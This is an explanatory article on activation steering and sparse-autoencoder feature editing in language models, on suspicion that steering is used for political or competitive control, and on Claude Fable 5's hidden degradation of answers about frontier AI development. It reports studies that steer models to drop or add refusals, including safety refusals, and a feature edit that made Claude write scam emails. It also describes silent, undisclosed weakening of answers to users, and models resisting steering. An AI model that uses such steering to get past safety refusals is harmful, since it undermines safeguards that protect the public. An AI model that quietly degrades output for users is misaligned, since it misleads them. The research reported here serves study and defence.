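# Public suspicion that AI model steering is used for content control rather than safety

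## How activation steering and feature editing work

Activation steering is a technique in which a developer changes what a large language model writes by adjusting the numbers the model computes as it runs. The user's question and the trained model stay the same. Researchers use the technique to study models and to suppress harmful output. Many users, people who run open models, and free-speech advocates suspect that companies also use it, or soon will, to keep lawful opinions out of answers or to protect their own business.

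The suspicion became a public dispute in June 2026, over Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5. A month later, the US Federal Trade Commission put forward a proposal on "steering". The agency uses the term for almost any design choice, including training, that moves a model's output toward some objective. Engineers use it more narrowly, for an operation that can be written in one line.

### The formula

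A language model turns text into numbers, processes them through a stack of stages called layers, and turns the result back into text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as "long lists of numbers". In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers.

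A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself. Concepts seem to correspond to directions, that is, to particular combinations of numbers rising and falling together. If the list held only two numbers, a direction would be an arrow on graph paper, and (3, 0) would mean three steps right and none up. Steering adds such an arrow:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

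Suppose a toy model has the activation (2, 5) halfway through a sentence, and the direction for cheerful text is (3, 0). Steering multiplies the direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activation. At strength 1 the new activation is (5, 5). At strength 0.5 it is (3.5, 5), a milder push, and at strength −1 it is (−1, 5), a push toward gloomy text. The later layers process the altered activation as they would any other. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, the parameters produced by training, so a developer can steer one request without affecting the next.

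Steering strength has a practical limit. At strength 10, the toy activation becomes (32, 5), far from anything the later layers received in training. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) observed the effects of excessive strength in real models summarising news, chats and scientific papers. Beyond a strength of about 2 in either direction, the summaries began to contain invented facts that suited the chosen sentiment or topic. Even stronger steering made the models repeat the same few words.

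### Finding a direction by contrast

Developers usually compute a steering vector, the direction they add to the model's activations, by comparing examples. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations at one layer for the words "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the second set from the first. Given the phrase "I hate you because", the model continued "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" without steering, and "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" with the vector added. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions that contained wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

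Two words give only a weak estimate of a direction, so later researchers average over many examples. The method in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) makes two copies of a multiple-choice question, one ending in the answer that shows the behaviour and the other in the answer that does not. Braun and his co-authors wrote 100 contrasting samples for each property they wanted to control.

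The toy model shows why averaging helps. Suppose two cheerful texts give (5, 2) and (3, 4), and two gloomy ones give (1, 4) and (1, 2). The cheerful average is (4, 3), the gloomy average is (1, 3), and the difference is (3, 0). The second number varied for reasons unrelated to mood, and averaging cancelled that variation.

The subtraction isolates cheerfulness only if the other differences between the examples are unrelated to it. If every cheerful example were also longer, and the second number tracked length, the subtraction might give (3, 2), and the "cheerfulness" vector would make answers longer too. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) treats this as a central problem of the method, since contrasting examples often differ in length, syntax, answer format and more. Such differences are one source of off-target effects, which are changes in behaviour that the developer did not intend.

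### Features and sparse autoencoders

Contrastive methods require someone to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a large set of directions, and people then try to work out what each one represents. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept is called a feature.

The autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its first half, the encoder, converts an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activation from that list:

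activation ≈ baseline + strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Training minimises the sum of the error in the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the total strength of the features in use. The penalty matters because models appear to pack more concepts into an activation than it has numbers. The two-number model might, for example, have three features: "steel" at (1, 0), "fog" at (0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" at (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.6, 1.2) could then be 1.6 of steel plus 1.2 of fog, for a total strength of 2.8, or the bridge feature alone at strength 2. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but training favours the bridge feature because its penalty is lower.

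Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at Anthropic with Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model then in use. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The rebuilt activations left up to 35% of the variation in the originals unexplained, and roughly 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active across ten million tokens.

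Features also have no labels at first, so researchers or another language model read the passages on which a feature is most active and write one. Templeton and her co-authors checked some labels by having a second model rate about 1,000 activations of each feature. The labels fitted strong activations well but weak ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A label is a hypothesis about what the feature's direction does, and turning up the feature also amplifies any effects of that direction that the label leaves out.

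Feature editing means raising, lowering or fixing the strength of one feature. The Anthropic researchers used "clamping", which holds a feature at a chosen strength whatever the text is about. If the toy bridge feature's maximum strength is 2, clamping it to ten times that maximum sets it to 20 and changes the activation from (1.6, 1.2) to (16, 12). This is equivalent to using the steering formula with a strength of 18, which is the target strength of 20 minus the existing strength of 2.

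### Golden Gate Claude

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and her co-authors published the results of clamping Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation. According to Anthropic's announcement, when asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none, but with the feature turned up it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

Later that week the company opened the altered model to the public for 24 hours. According to Anthropic, if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car longing to cross on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison describes asking for pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. The model's recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included wiping away the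 fog and keeping the bridge open to pedestrians.

This probably became the popular picture of steering because anyone could try it, the effect appeared in nearly every answer, and Anthropic stressed that it had used neither an instruction nor extra training, calling the edit "a precise, surgical change". The technology site VentureBeat reported that the researchers could turn features on, off or up by hand. In the same announcement, Anthropic also reported that turning up a feature for scam emails made Claude write one, which it would normally refuse to do. The company hoped the method would make models safer.

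Anthropic presented this demonstration as a step toward safety, but within days it had also raised the worry that steering could be used for political ends. A post by the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), asked readers to imagine a model "feature-steered to produce outputs more favorable for a given politician". The post offered no evidence that anyone had done this.

Steering is usually messier and less conspicuous than the demonstration suggests. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic experiments on the open model Llama 3.1 in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They could steer the model, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. The Hugging Face author dlouapre built an Eiffel Tower version on the same family of models and found that only a narrow range of strengths was usable. When asked who it was,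 the model claimed to be a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. On a question about business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8 but worked at 11.

A subtler example from the original research is more relevant to the suspicion, because few users would have noticed anything wrong with the steered answer. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude answered "Walk". When the researchers turned up a feature for transit infrastructure, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

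### Other ways to get the same answer

Steering is one of several tools that a developer has for changing an answer, and it is not the most common.

| Method | What the developer changes | What a user can observe |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions placed ahead of the conversation | The answer; the instructions only if the developer publishes them or the model repeats them |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | A habit that persists across conversations, with no sign of where it came from |
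| Classifier that blocks or reroutes | Nothing inside the model; a separate program checks the text and stops the request or passes it to another model | A refusal or notice if the developer shows one; otherwise perhaps a drop in quality |
| Activation steering | The activations, during the run | The answer; at high strength, repetition or an obsession with one subject |

The methods look so similar to the user across the rows because steering, system prompts and fine-tuning all affect the model's activations, and the user sees only the resulting text. A system prompt changes the activations because the model computes them from text, while fine-tuning changes the weights that compute them. A classifier can send the question to a different model. In every case, the response doesn't show which method was used.

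A model's behavior can mislead observers about its cause. OpenAI reported in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the increase to training. It had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the habit spread to answers outside that personality. To an outside observer, the increase could easily have looked like the result of amplifying a goblin feature. OpenAI then added a written instruction to the model in its coding tool to reduce mentions of goblins, and published a command that let users remove the instruction.

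In the Eiffel Tower experiment, dlouapre compared steering with prompting by giving an unsteered copy of the model a system prompt telling it to mention the tower in every answer. On a combined score for mentioning the tower, following the user's request and writing fluently, the prompted model got 1.67 out of 2 and the steered one got 0.44.

Other comparisons also tend to favour prompting, though by less. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two small open models. No form of activation steering expressed the target concept more strongly than their main prompting method without causing more side effects. Braun and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that steering was stronger than prompting in small models and about equal in large ones, and that combining the two gave the best control. The ranking is still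 disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that differences in experimental design make such conclusions hard to draw.

These results may not carry over to the largest commercial models. If they do, a company that only wanted slanted answers would have little technical reason to use steering instead of a hidden instruction in the system prompt. Concealment would be a better reason, because users sometimes get a model to repeat its system prompt, and a steering vector contains no text to repeat.

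### Three purposes

A developer can use any of these methods for safety, content control or competitive restriction. A safety use, such as turning down a feature for biological weapons, is meant to prevent serious harm or to test or correct dangerous behaviour in the model. Content control is meant to restrict or slant lawful information or opinion, as in the UCSF laboratory's hypothetical about a politician. A competitive restriction is meant to protect the developer's market position, for instance by making a model worse at helping customers build a rival. These distinctions depend on the developer's intent, which a user cannot determine from an answer. The direction being steered may not reveal it either. Researchers have found a "refusal direction" whose strength tracks whether a model will refuse or comply, and a developer could steer along it for any of these purposes.

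People also disagree about where safety ends and content control begins. In 2024 Anthropic listed "debiasing" and the complete removal of some dangerous subject matter as possible uses of its research. Ronge and his co-authors describe a later Anthropic experiment in which turning up a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered a model's score on a test of social bias. The developer can reasonably describe that edit as correcting a flaw, and a user who rejects the test's idea of bias can just as accurately describe it as slant. Removing dangerous subject matter raises a similar difficulty, because much of the biology behind a weapon is also lawful to teach.

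In June 2026, a plan by Anthropic raised the question of where safety ends and competition begins. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the company's plan to limit Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models, without telling the user, through altered prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning. Anthropic cited the danger of AI speeding up its own development, and in the next sentence cited its ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

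## Why the same technique can serve safety and censorship

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, which may include explaining how to build a bomb or saying what happened in Beijing in June 1989. Many people would call the first refusal safety and the second censorship. But a model can represent the two refusals so similarly that one steering vector strengthens or weakens both.

How closely a model's safety refusals and political refusals are linked matters to the suspicion about steering. If nobody can separate them, a company that steers for safety also restricts political speech, whether it means to or not. But if a developer can steer one without the other, political refusals are a choice, and outsiders can reasonably ask for measurements.

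### The refusal direction

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses, and later work on political refusals builds on that result. Researchers find this direction by comparing the model's average activations on prompts it refuses with those on prompts it answers. Suppose the activations in the two-number toy model average (2, 6) on refused prompts and (2, 2) on answered ones. The refusal direction is the difference, (0, 4).

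A borderline question, such as one about the chemistry of fireworks, might have the activation (3, 4), halfway between the two groups. Adding half of the refusal direction gives (3, 6), which resembles the activations of prompts the model refuses. Subtracting half gives (3, 2), which resembles those of prompts it answers. The sign of the coefficient determines whether the model refuses more or less, and its size determines by how much. The arithmetic is the same whether the subject is bombs or politics, because the subject matter enters only through the examples the developer chose to compare.

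Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, applied this idea to eight open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and 01.AI, with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. They use the word "censorship" for both safety and political refusals because they think which restrictions count as censorship depends on the observer's values.

The first word of an answer is a poor sign of refusal, since both "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" start with "I", and some answers apologise and then comply. Cyberey and Evans therefore sampled longer openings for each prompt and searched them for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They scored each opening 1 for refusal, −1 for compliance and 0 if it was unclear, then weighted each score by how likely the model was to produce that opening. A prompt with a 70% chance of refusal, 20% of compliance and 10% of something unclear would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. They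 used these scores to build the vector. To test it, they had a separate moderation model, WildGuard, estimate the probability that each answer was a refusal.

Their coefficient runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the models began to refuse harmless everyday instructions. The average probability of refusing one rose from 3% or less in every model to at least 93% in six of the eight, 69% in Yi-1.5-6B and 47% in Llama 2. With a negative coefficient the models refused less, and the change between the two extremes was gradual. Even at zero the method has an effect, because it first cancels any refusal signal in the prompt. Near zero, the models refused about half of the test requests.

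A researcher with access to the weights can also use the vector to measure the model's tendency to refuse without changing it. The further a prompt's activation lay along the refusal direction, the more likely the model was to refuse.

### Suppressed reasoning in DeepSeek's smaller models

Refusal is the easiest form of censorship to count, but Cyberey and Evans found another form, in which a model leaves its reasoning blank, that a count of refusals would miss. DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released smaller "distilled" models trained on R1's outputs. Cyberey and Evans gave three of these models 513 harmful prompts, 500 harmless ones, and 1,455 on subjects that researchers expected the Chinese Communist Party to find objectionable. They counted refusal phrases and the times a model closed its reasoning section without writing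 anything in it.

| Model size (parameters) | Refusal phrase, harmful prompts | Refusal phrase, political prompts | No reasoning, harmful prompts | No reasoning, political prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.6% | 25.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% |
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| 32 billion | 25.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% |

All three models refused political prompts more often than harmful ones. They skipped their reasoning on most political prompts but on no more than 3% of harmless ones. The 7-billion-parameter model answered about 44% of the political prompts with neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase. These answers often followed the Chinese government's position, and a simple count would have recorded them as compliance.

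The evidence of censorship is that the models' skipped reasoning was so concentrated on one kind of subject. An empty reasoning section doesn't prove censorship by itself, because DeepSeek had already noted that its models sometimes skip the step, and it recommends forcing them to start reasoning. The pattern is also evidence about training, since DeepSeek had built the behaviour into the weights and nobody was steering the models when they skipped.

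To undo the habit, Cyberey and Evans then computed a second direction, for suppressed reasoning. They found that a negative coefficient made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to reason and a positive one made it more likely to skip reasoning. A web summary of *Steering the CensorShip* includes some of the results. When asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989, the unsteered model gave no reasoning and declined to answer. At a coefficient of −1.6, it reasoned at length, then described the Tiananmen Square protests and the government's use of force. Its answer also misdated the start of the demonstrations to June 4; they began in April.

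Another prompt asked for arguments that Taiwan should break from China. Without steering, the model answered that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China. At a coefficient of −0.5, it produced a muddled list that included a proposal to make Taiwan a special province of China. At −1.5, it argued for independence, but its reasoning included the false claim that Taiwan won international recognition as an independent nation in 1971. Taiwan's government actually lost China's seat at the United Nations that year. Steering removed the block in these examples but did not make the answers reliable. A reader who saw only the three Taiwan answers might also struggle to tell at which coefficient censorship stopped and slant in the other direction began.

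Cyberey and Evans call their method "agnostic to the purpose of the censorship". A dissident could use it to read about banned subjects, or a criminal to get help with phishing. They also imagine a vendor that steers its model toward refusal for underage users and compliance for business customers, much as search engines offer different safety settings. They give no example of a company doing this.

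### Removing political refusals and keeping the others

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), of the company Multiverse Computing, tested whether they could reduce a model's political refusals without changing its safety refusals. This question is narrower and bears more directly on the suspicion. They worked mainly with Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, and repeated the test on two 4-billion-parameter models.

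Searching for stock refusal phrases did not work on these models. The 80-billion-parameter model, for example, answered a sensitive question with a paragraph about China's "healthy, positive" internet environment, without an explicit refusal. The researchers instead had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, label five answers to each prompt as refusals or not, so that deflection, omission and official talking points would also count as refusals. Their rates therefore aren't comparable with the phrase counts in the table above.

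The researchers used two main test sets. One has 340 sensitive prompts about Chinese politics. The other, JailbreakBench, has 100 requests that they thought any model should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud or disinformation.

| Model | Political refusals before | Political refusals after | Harmful-request refusals before | Harmful-request refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, reasoning | 92.35% | 23.82% | 99% | 99% |
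| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.47% | 34.71% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | 89.12% | 32.65% | 99% | 55% |

In the top row, political refusals fell by about three quarters, and the model still refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests. This was the best result from the eight combinations of method and example prompts that the researchers tried on that model. The other seven all removed fewer political refusals, and with them the model refused between 81% and 92% of the harmful requests.

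The results depended much on the choice of examples. The best-performing combination used 5,209 prompts, including coding problems, mathematics and ordinary conversation. When the researchers applied the same method using only examples about China, political refusals fell no lower than 47% and harmful-request refusals dropped to 90%. A developer who steers with a narrow set of examples may therefore change refusals unintentionally.

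The small models were much worse at separating the two. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that a larger model represents different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one compresses them into similar representations. That would explain the results in the table, but three models from one family aren't enough to establish it, and the largest also differs from the others in design.

The researchers aimed to reduce political refusals to between 30% and 40%, because some of the 340 prompts could count as incitement to insurrection. They describe a rate of 23.82% as full removal. By their own target, the steering may have removed some refusals that they considered justified. The steered model's score on engineering questions also dropped from 76.88% to 67.70%, though its scores in school mathematics and instruction-following barely changed. The researchers measured whether the model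 answered but didn't check whether its answers were true, which matters in cases like the Tiananmen example.

### Creating political refusals

García-Ferrero and colleagues then applied the same vectors with a positive coefficient instead of a negative one, to try to make the 80-billion-parameter model refuse questions about world politics, such as whether the European Union would be better off without Ursula von der Leyen as president. Steering raised the refusal rate on these questions from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on ordinary prompts, and to 72% with a modest rise in refusals of other prompts. When they pushed the rate toward 100%, the model refused most prompts of any kind and became largely unusable.

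This is probably the closest laboratory match to what suspicious users fear. The researchers learned the vectors largely from refusals about Chinese politics, but the vectors carried over to questions about European leaders and Britain's health service. They present this as a way to improve safety in constrained settings, for example where an operator wants an assistant to stay out of politics. That can be an ordinary business decision, but a user who can't get an answer about the health service may still call it censorship.

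The experiment also shows that a crude political filter of this kind is easy to notice, because the model starts refusing requests about recipes and homework too. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem with a gate that switches the vector on only when a prompt matches a chosen pattern. Safety researchers use the same idea, called conditional steering, to reduce the side effects of their own interventions. Better targeting helps both safety and censorship, and it would also make a political filter harder to notice.

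### How far the two uses come apart

Developers of large models can't assume that political refusals are an unavoidable by-product of safety, since at least one method removed most of them and kept the safety refusals. It would also be wrong for critics to assume that a company that steers for safety is filtering political answers too. In the two small models, though, a change aimed at one kind of refusal clearly changed the other.

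García-Ferrero and colleagues also argue that refusal is spread over many dimensions, in contrast to the earlier picture of a single direction, because the ten largest numbers in their refusal vector account for only 1.9% of its total magnitude. This doesn't rule out a single direction, which usually mixes many numbers, as the toy Golden Gate Bridge direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes two. The refusal rates are better evidence that the model has more than one kind of refusal.

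Measuring the separation requires a broad definition of refusal and at least two sets of prompts, one political and one harmful, each run before and after the change. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) defines political censorship as a subset of refusals, so it leaves out "soft censorship" such as historical revisionism and selective framing. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that models developed in China deflect more when the conversation is in Chinese, so an evaluation in English would record much of this as compliance. In both cases, a falling refusal rate could mean that the model has started to answer, or only that it has become better at avoiding the question without refusing.

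### What else changes when a developer steers

Steering can also change answers that have nothing to do with refusal, perhaps because the directions for different features can overlap. In a toy example, a developer tries to prevent poisonings by turning down a feature for dangerous chemistry, whose direction is (0.8, 0.6), while the model's caution about medical advice lies along (0, 1). Steering at a strength of −5 changes the activation by (−4, −3), which reduces the chemistry feature as planned but also lowers medical caution by 3. The model would then give bolder answers to users who ask about drug doses.

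Some overlap is hard to avoid because so many concepts share each activation. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) states that "steering is never perfectly targeted" and reports that features with many close neighbours pushed a model past a refusal threshold at a much lower steering strength than isolated features did.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early test on a commercial model, had already found such effects in political answers. It examined 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, and included the neutrality experiment mentioned earlier. The researchers varied the steering strength from −20 to 20 and found a "sweet spot" between −5 and 5, where the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions held up for all 29 features. Outside that range, accuracy dropped steeply.

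Inside the sweet spot, some features did roughly what their labels suggested. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced the model's score for age bias by 17% and for disability bias by 7%. Other features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the score for gender bias by 10% and the score for age bias, which has no obvious connection with the feature, by 13%. Anthropic's explanation was that the labels are based on the text that activates a feature, so they don't reliably predict the effect of turning it up.

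As expected, over the same range, the feature "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" raised the share of anti-abortion choices by 50%. It also raised anti-immigration choices by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration itself moved them by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "Political neutrality and independence" increased anti-abortion choices from 32% to 50% and anti-immigration choices by 24%. Anthropic interpreted the abortion result as neutrality because the model's choices then split evenly, but a user accustomed to the old answers would have seen a shift to the right.

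All of these shifts happened in the range where general-knowledge tests showed few problems, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed them. The study was small, covering 29 features out of millions, and it relied on multiple-choice questions with only ten samples for each. Anthropic also found that changing the prompt had comparable effects on the abortion and immigration questions, so the problem may not be unique to steering. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

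### Safety steering and political views

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), first released as SteeringControl, later looked for side effects more systematically. It applied five steering methods to three small open models. Each experiment steered a model toward one goal, such as fewer invented facts or less social bias, and then tested its other behaviors. The project used 17 datasets in all.

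They summarise the unintended changes in a number they call entanglement. To compute it, they square the change on each unrelated test, average the squares and take the square root. If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, the squares are 9 and 16, their average is 12.5, and the entanglement is about 3.5. Squaring stops a shift to the left on one test from cancelling a shift to the right on another.

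Reasoning ability barely changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviour, such as flattery, and moral and political judgement changed the most. When the researchers steered two models to contradict their source documents less often, Gemma-2-2B became more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B became more right-leaning. These shifts were especially large when the researchers turned off a filter that normally rejects vectors that change answers to ordinary prompts too much.

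Few people would object to editing a model so that it makes fewer things up. A developer could do this with no political aim and still change the political slant of the model's answers. Users who noticed the change would be correct, but the change alone wouldn't show that the developer had a political motive. The developer, however, couldn't honestly deny the change without having tested for it.

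Conditional steering usually caused less entanglement than steering with neither a gate nor the filter, and was about as effective. But it did poorly when the aim was to reduce bias, probably because the test questions looked so much like ordinary prompts that the gate opened too often. The 2026 conference version of *SteeringSafety* expands the tests from seven areas to nine and again reports that results depend on the combination of method and model, so a clean result on one model is weak evidence of how the method will perform on another.

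### How common side effects are, and whether anyone can predict them

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure side effects across 67 behaviours, from concise answers to the detection of harmful intent, in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. They could reliably steer roughly 50 of the behaviours in each model. For each of those, they varied the steering strength and had another language model score all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

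Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007, so noise alone doesn't explain the effects. In one model, steering the model to take more initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Some safety interventions may therefore be fairly narrow, but a developer would have to measure each one to know.

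About 64% of the variation in the side effects fell along a single axis, from elaborate, explanatory answers to terse ones, which has little to do with opinion. A user might think the model has become lazy or long-winded. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed that axis.

Ong and colleagues found that checking whether two directions overlap before steering, as the toy example suggests, is a poor way to predict side effects. The best measure of overlap explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and overlap with the refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusals. One reason is that two behaviors can have opposite effects on each other, but the overlap between their directions is the same whichever one is steered. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering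 toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Another reason is that later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the answer.

The researchers did better by estimating how those layers would carry the vector forward. For the side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A developer could use such a forecast to decide where to look, but it is too rough to replace testing.

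It also matters which steering strengths and languages are tested. In new results from their comparison of 23 methods, Yang and colleagues report that side effects generally grew with steering strength. They also tested vectors built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The vectors usually still had the intended effect, but for 11 of 13 methods on the smaller model, the answers strayed further from the question than they had in English. An intervention could therefore pass an English-only check and still serve Korean users noticeably worse.

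*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) offers a useful way to sort these tests. In it, Goyal and Daumé study steering that is meant to cure over-refusal, as when a model won't explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They split precision, which they call specificity, into three parts:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it still handles closely related requests properly, which here means refusing the truly harmful ones.
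- Robust specificity means that it goes on doing so in unfamiliar conditions, including when users try to trick it.

Across four small models, steering mostly passed the general and control tests but consistently made the models easier to trick into unsafe answers. Goyal and Daumé also reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Two included checks on closely related behaviour, and none included checks on whether that behaviour held up in unfamiliar conditions. Many published claims that steering is precise are therefore based on fluency and exam scores.

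A developer who says that a steering vector meant to suppress weapons advice does not affect lawful speech, including political speech, would need to test more than the model's general knowledge. The tests would also need to cover closely related requests, such as questions about the history of chemical warfare or the case for gun control, and unfamiliar conditions, such as other languages and unusual wording.

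### Models that resist steering

A model sometimes corrects itself while a developer is steering it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain everyday subjects while turning up an unrelated feature. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and turned up a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, with a stray reference to a law of optics.

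Recoveries like this were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, the researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 responses. When they added an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic, Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose to 14.8%. They counted only explicit restarts, so these figures exclude any responses that returned to the subject without one.

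McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model's resistance to steering could protect it against hostile tampering but could equally defeat a safety intervention, because "the model has no way to distinguish the two." Resistance also offers users little protection against slanted answers. Much of the self-correction seems to be a reaction to text already in the answer. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the large model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. An answer on immigration that leans slightly to one side is still on topic, unlike a paragraph about body positions in an answer about probability, so the model may not correct it.

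## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with a safeguard that weakened certain answers without telling the user. The safeguard applied to requests for help building advanced language models, and Anthropic named steering vectors as one way it might weaken the answers. AI researchers objected loudly. Within about two days, the company apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible but did not remove it.

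### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, has the same weights but more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its Fable 5 launch post, Anthropic said classifiers would check requests for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any flagged request, and the user would get a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

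Anthropic described a fourth restriction only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the next day, reproduces the passage in full. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Fable's effectiveness at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were the systems that run a model's initial training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the limits would "not be visible to the user".

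| Subject of the request | What happens to a flagged request | Notice to the user | Where Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Opus 4.8 answers | Yes | Launch post and system card |
| Frontier language models, at launch | Fable 5 answers less effectively | No | System card only |
| Frontier language models, after the reversal | Opus 4.8 answers, or the request fails with a stated reason | Yes | Public statement and revised system card |

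Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply that the limits would affect a noticeable share of those organisations' requests. If 100,000 organisations sent 100 requests each, the limits would affect 3,000 of the 10 million requests. Nearly all of those 3,000 would come from fewer than 100 organisations, making up about 30% or more of their requests. The real share was probably lower, because companies that build AI are likely to be heavier users than average.

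Someone who read only the launch post would have concluded that every new restriction came with a notice. The essay called the omission "quite misleading", which seems fair, since Anthropic had introduced its list as the areas the classifiers cover. The company did publish the policy on launch day, but it concealed each use of the policy.

Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in the system card and ruled out switching models. But Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found Fable quietly passing requests to a lesser model, and that the documentation did not disclose this.

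### Three possible methods

Anthropic listed three ways of weakening an answer: prompt modification, steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A developer can apply any of the three only to requests that a detector flags, much as conditional steering does.

Anthropic introduced the list with "such as" and did not specify which method it used. The revised *System Card* (2026) refers to "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which could describe any of the listed methods. There is therefore good evidence that Anthropic built a hidden intervention, but none that a steering vector changed an answer for a member of the public.

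The hidden limits apparently did go live, if only briefly. In the revised card, Anthropic refers to "the version of these safeguards we launched". Readers could easily think otherwise from coverage such as The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, which reported that Anthropic "had planned" to degrade the model's performance.

### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave was that it didn't want to speed up AI development everywhere. It feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe the danger was. It also said that recent models could accelerate their own development. In the extreme version of this, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better one, which then helps build the next.

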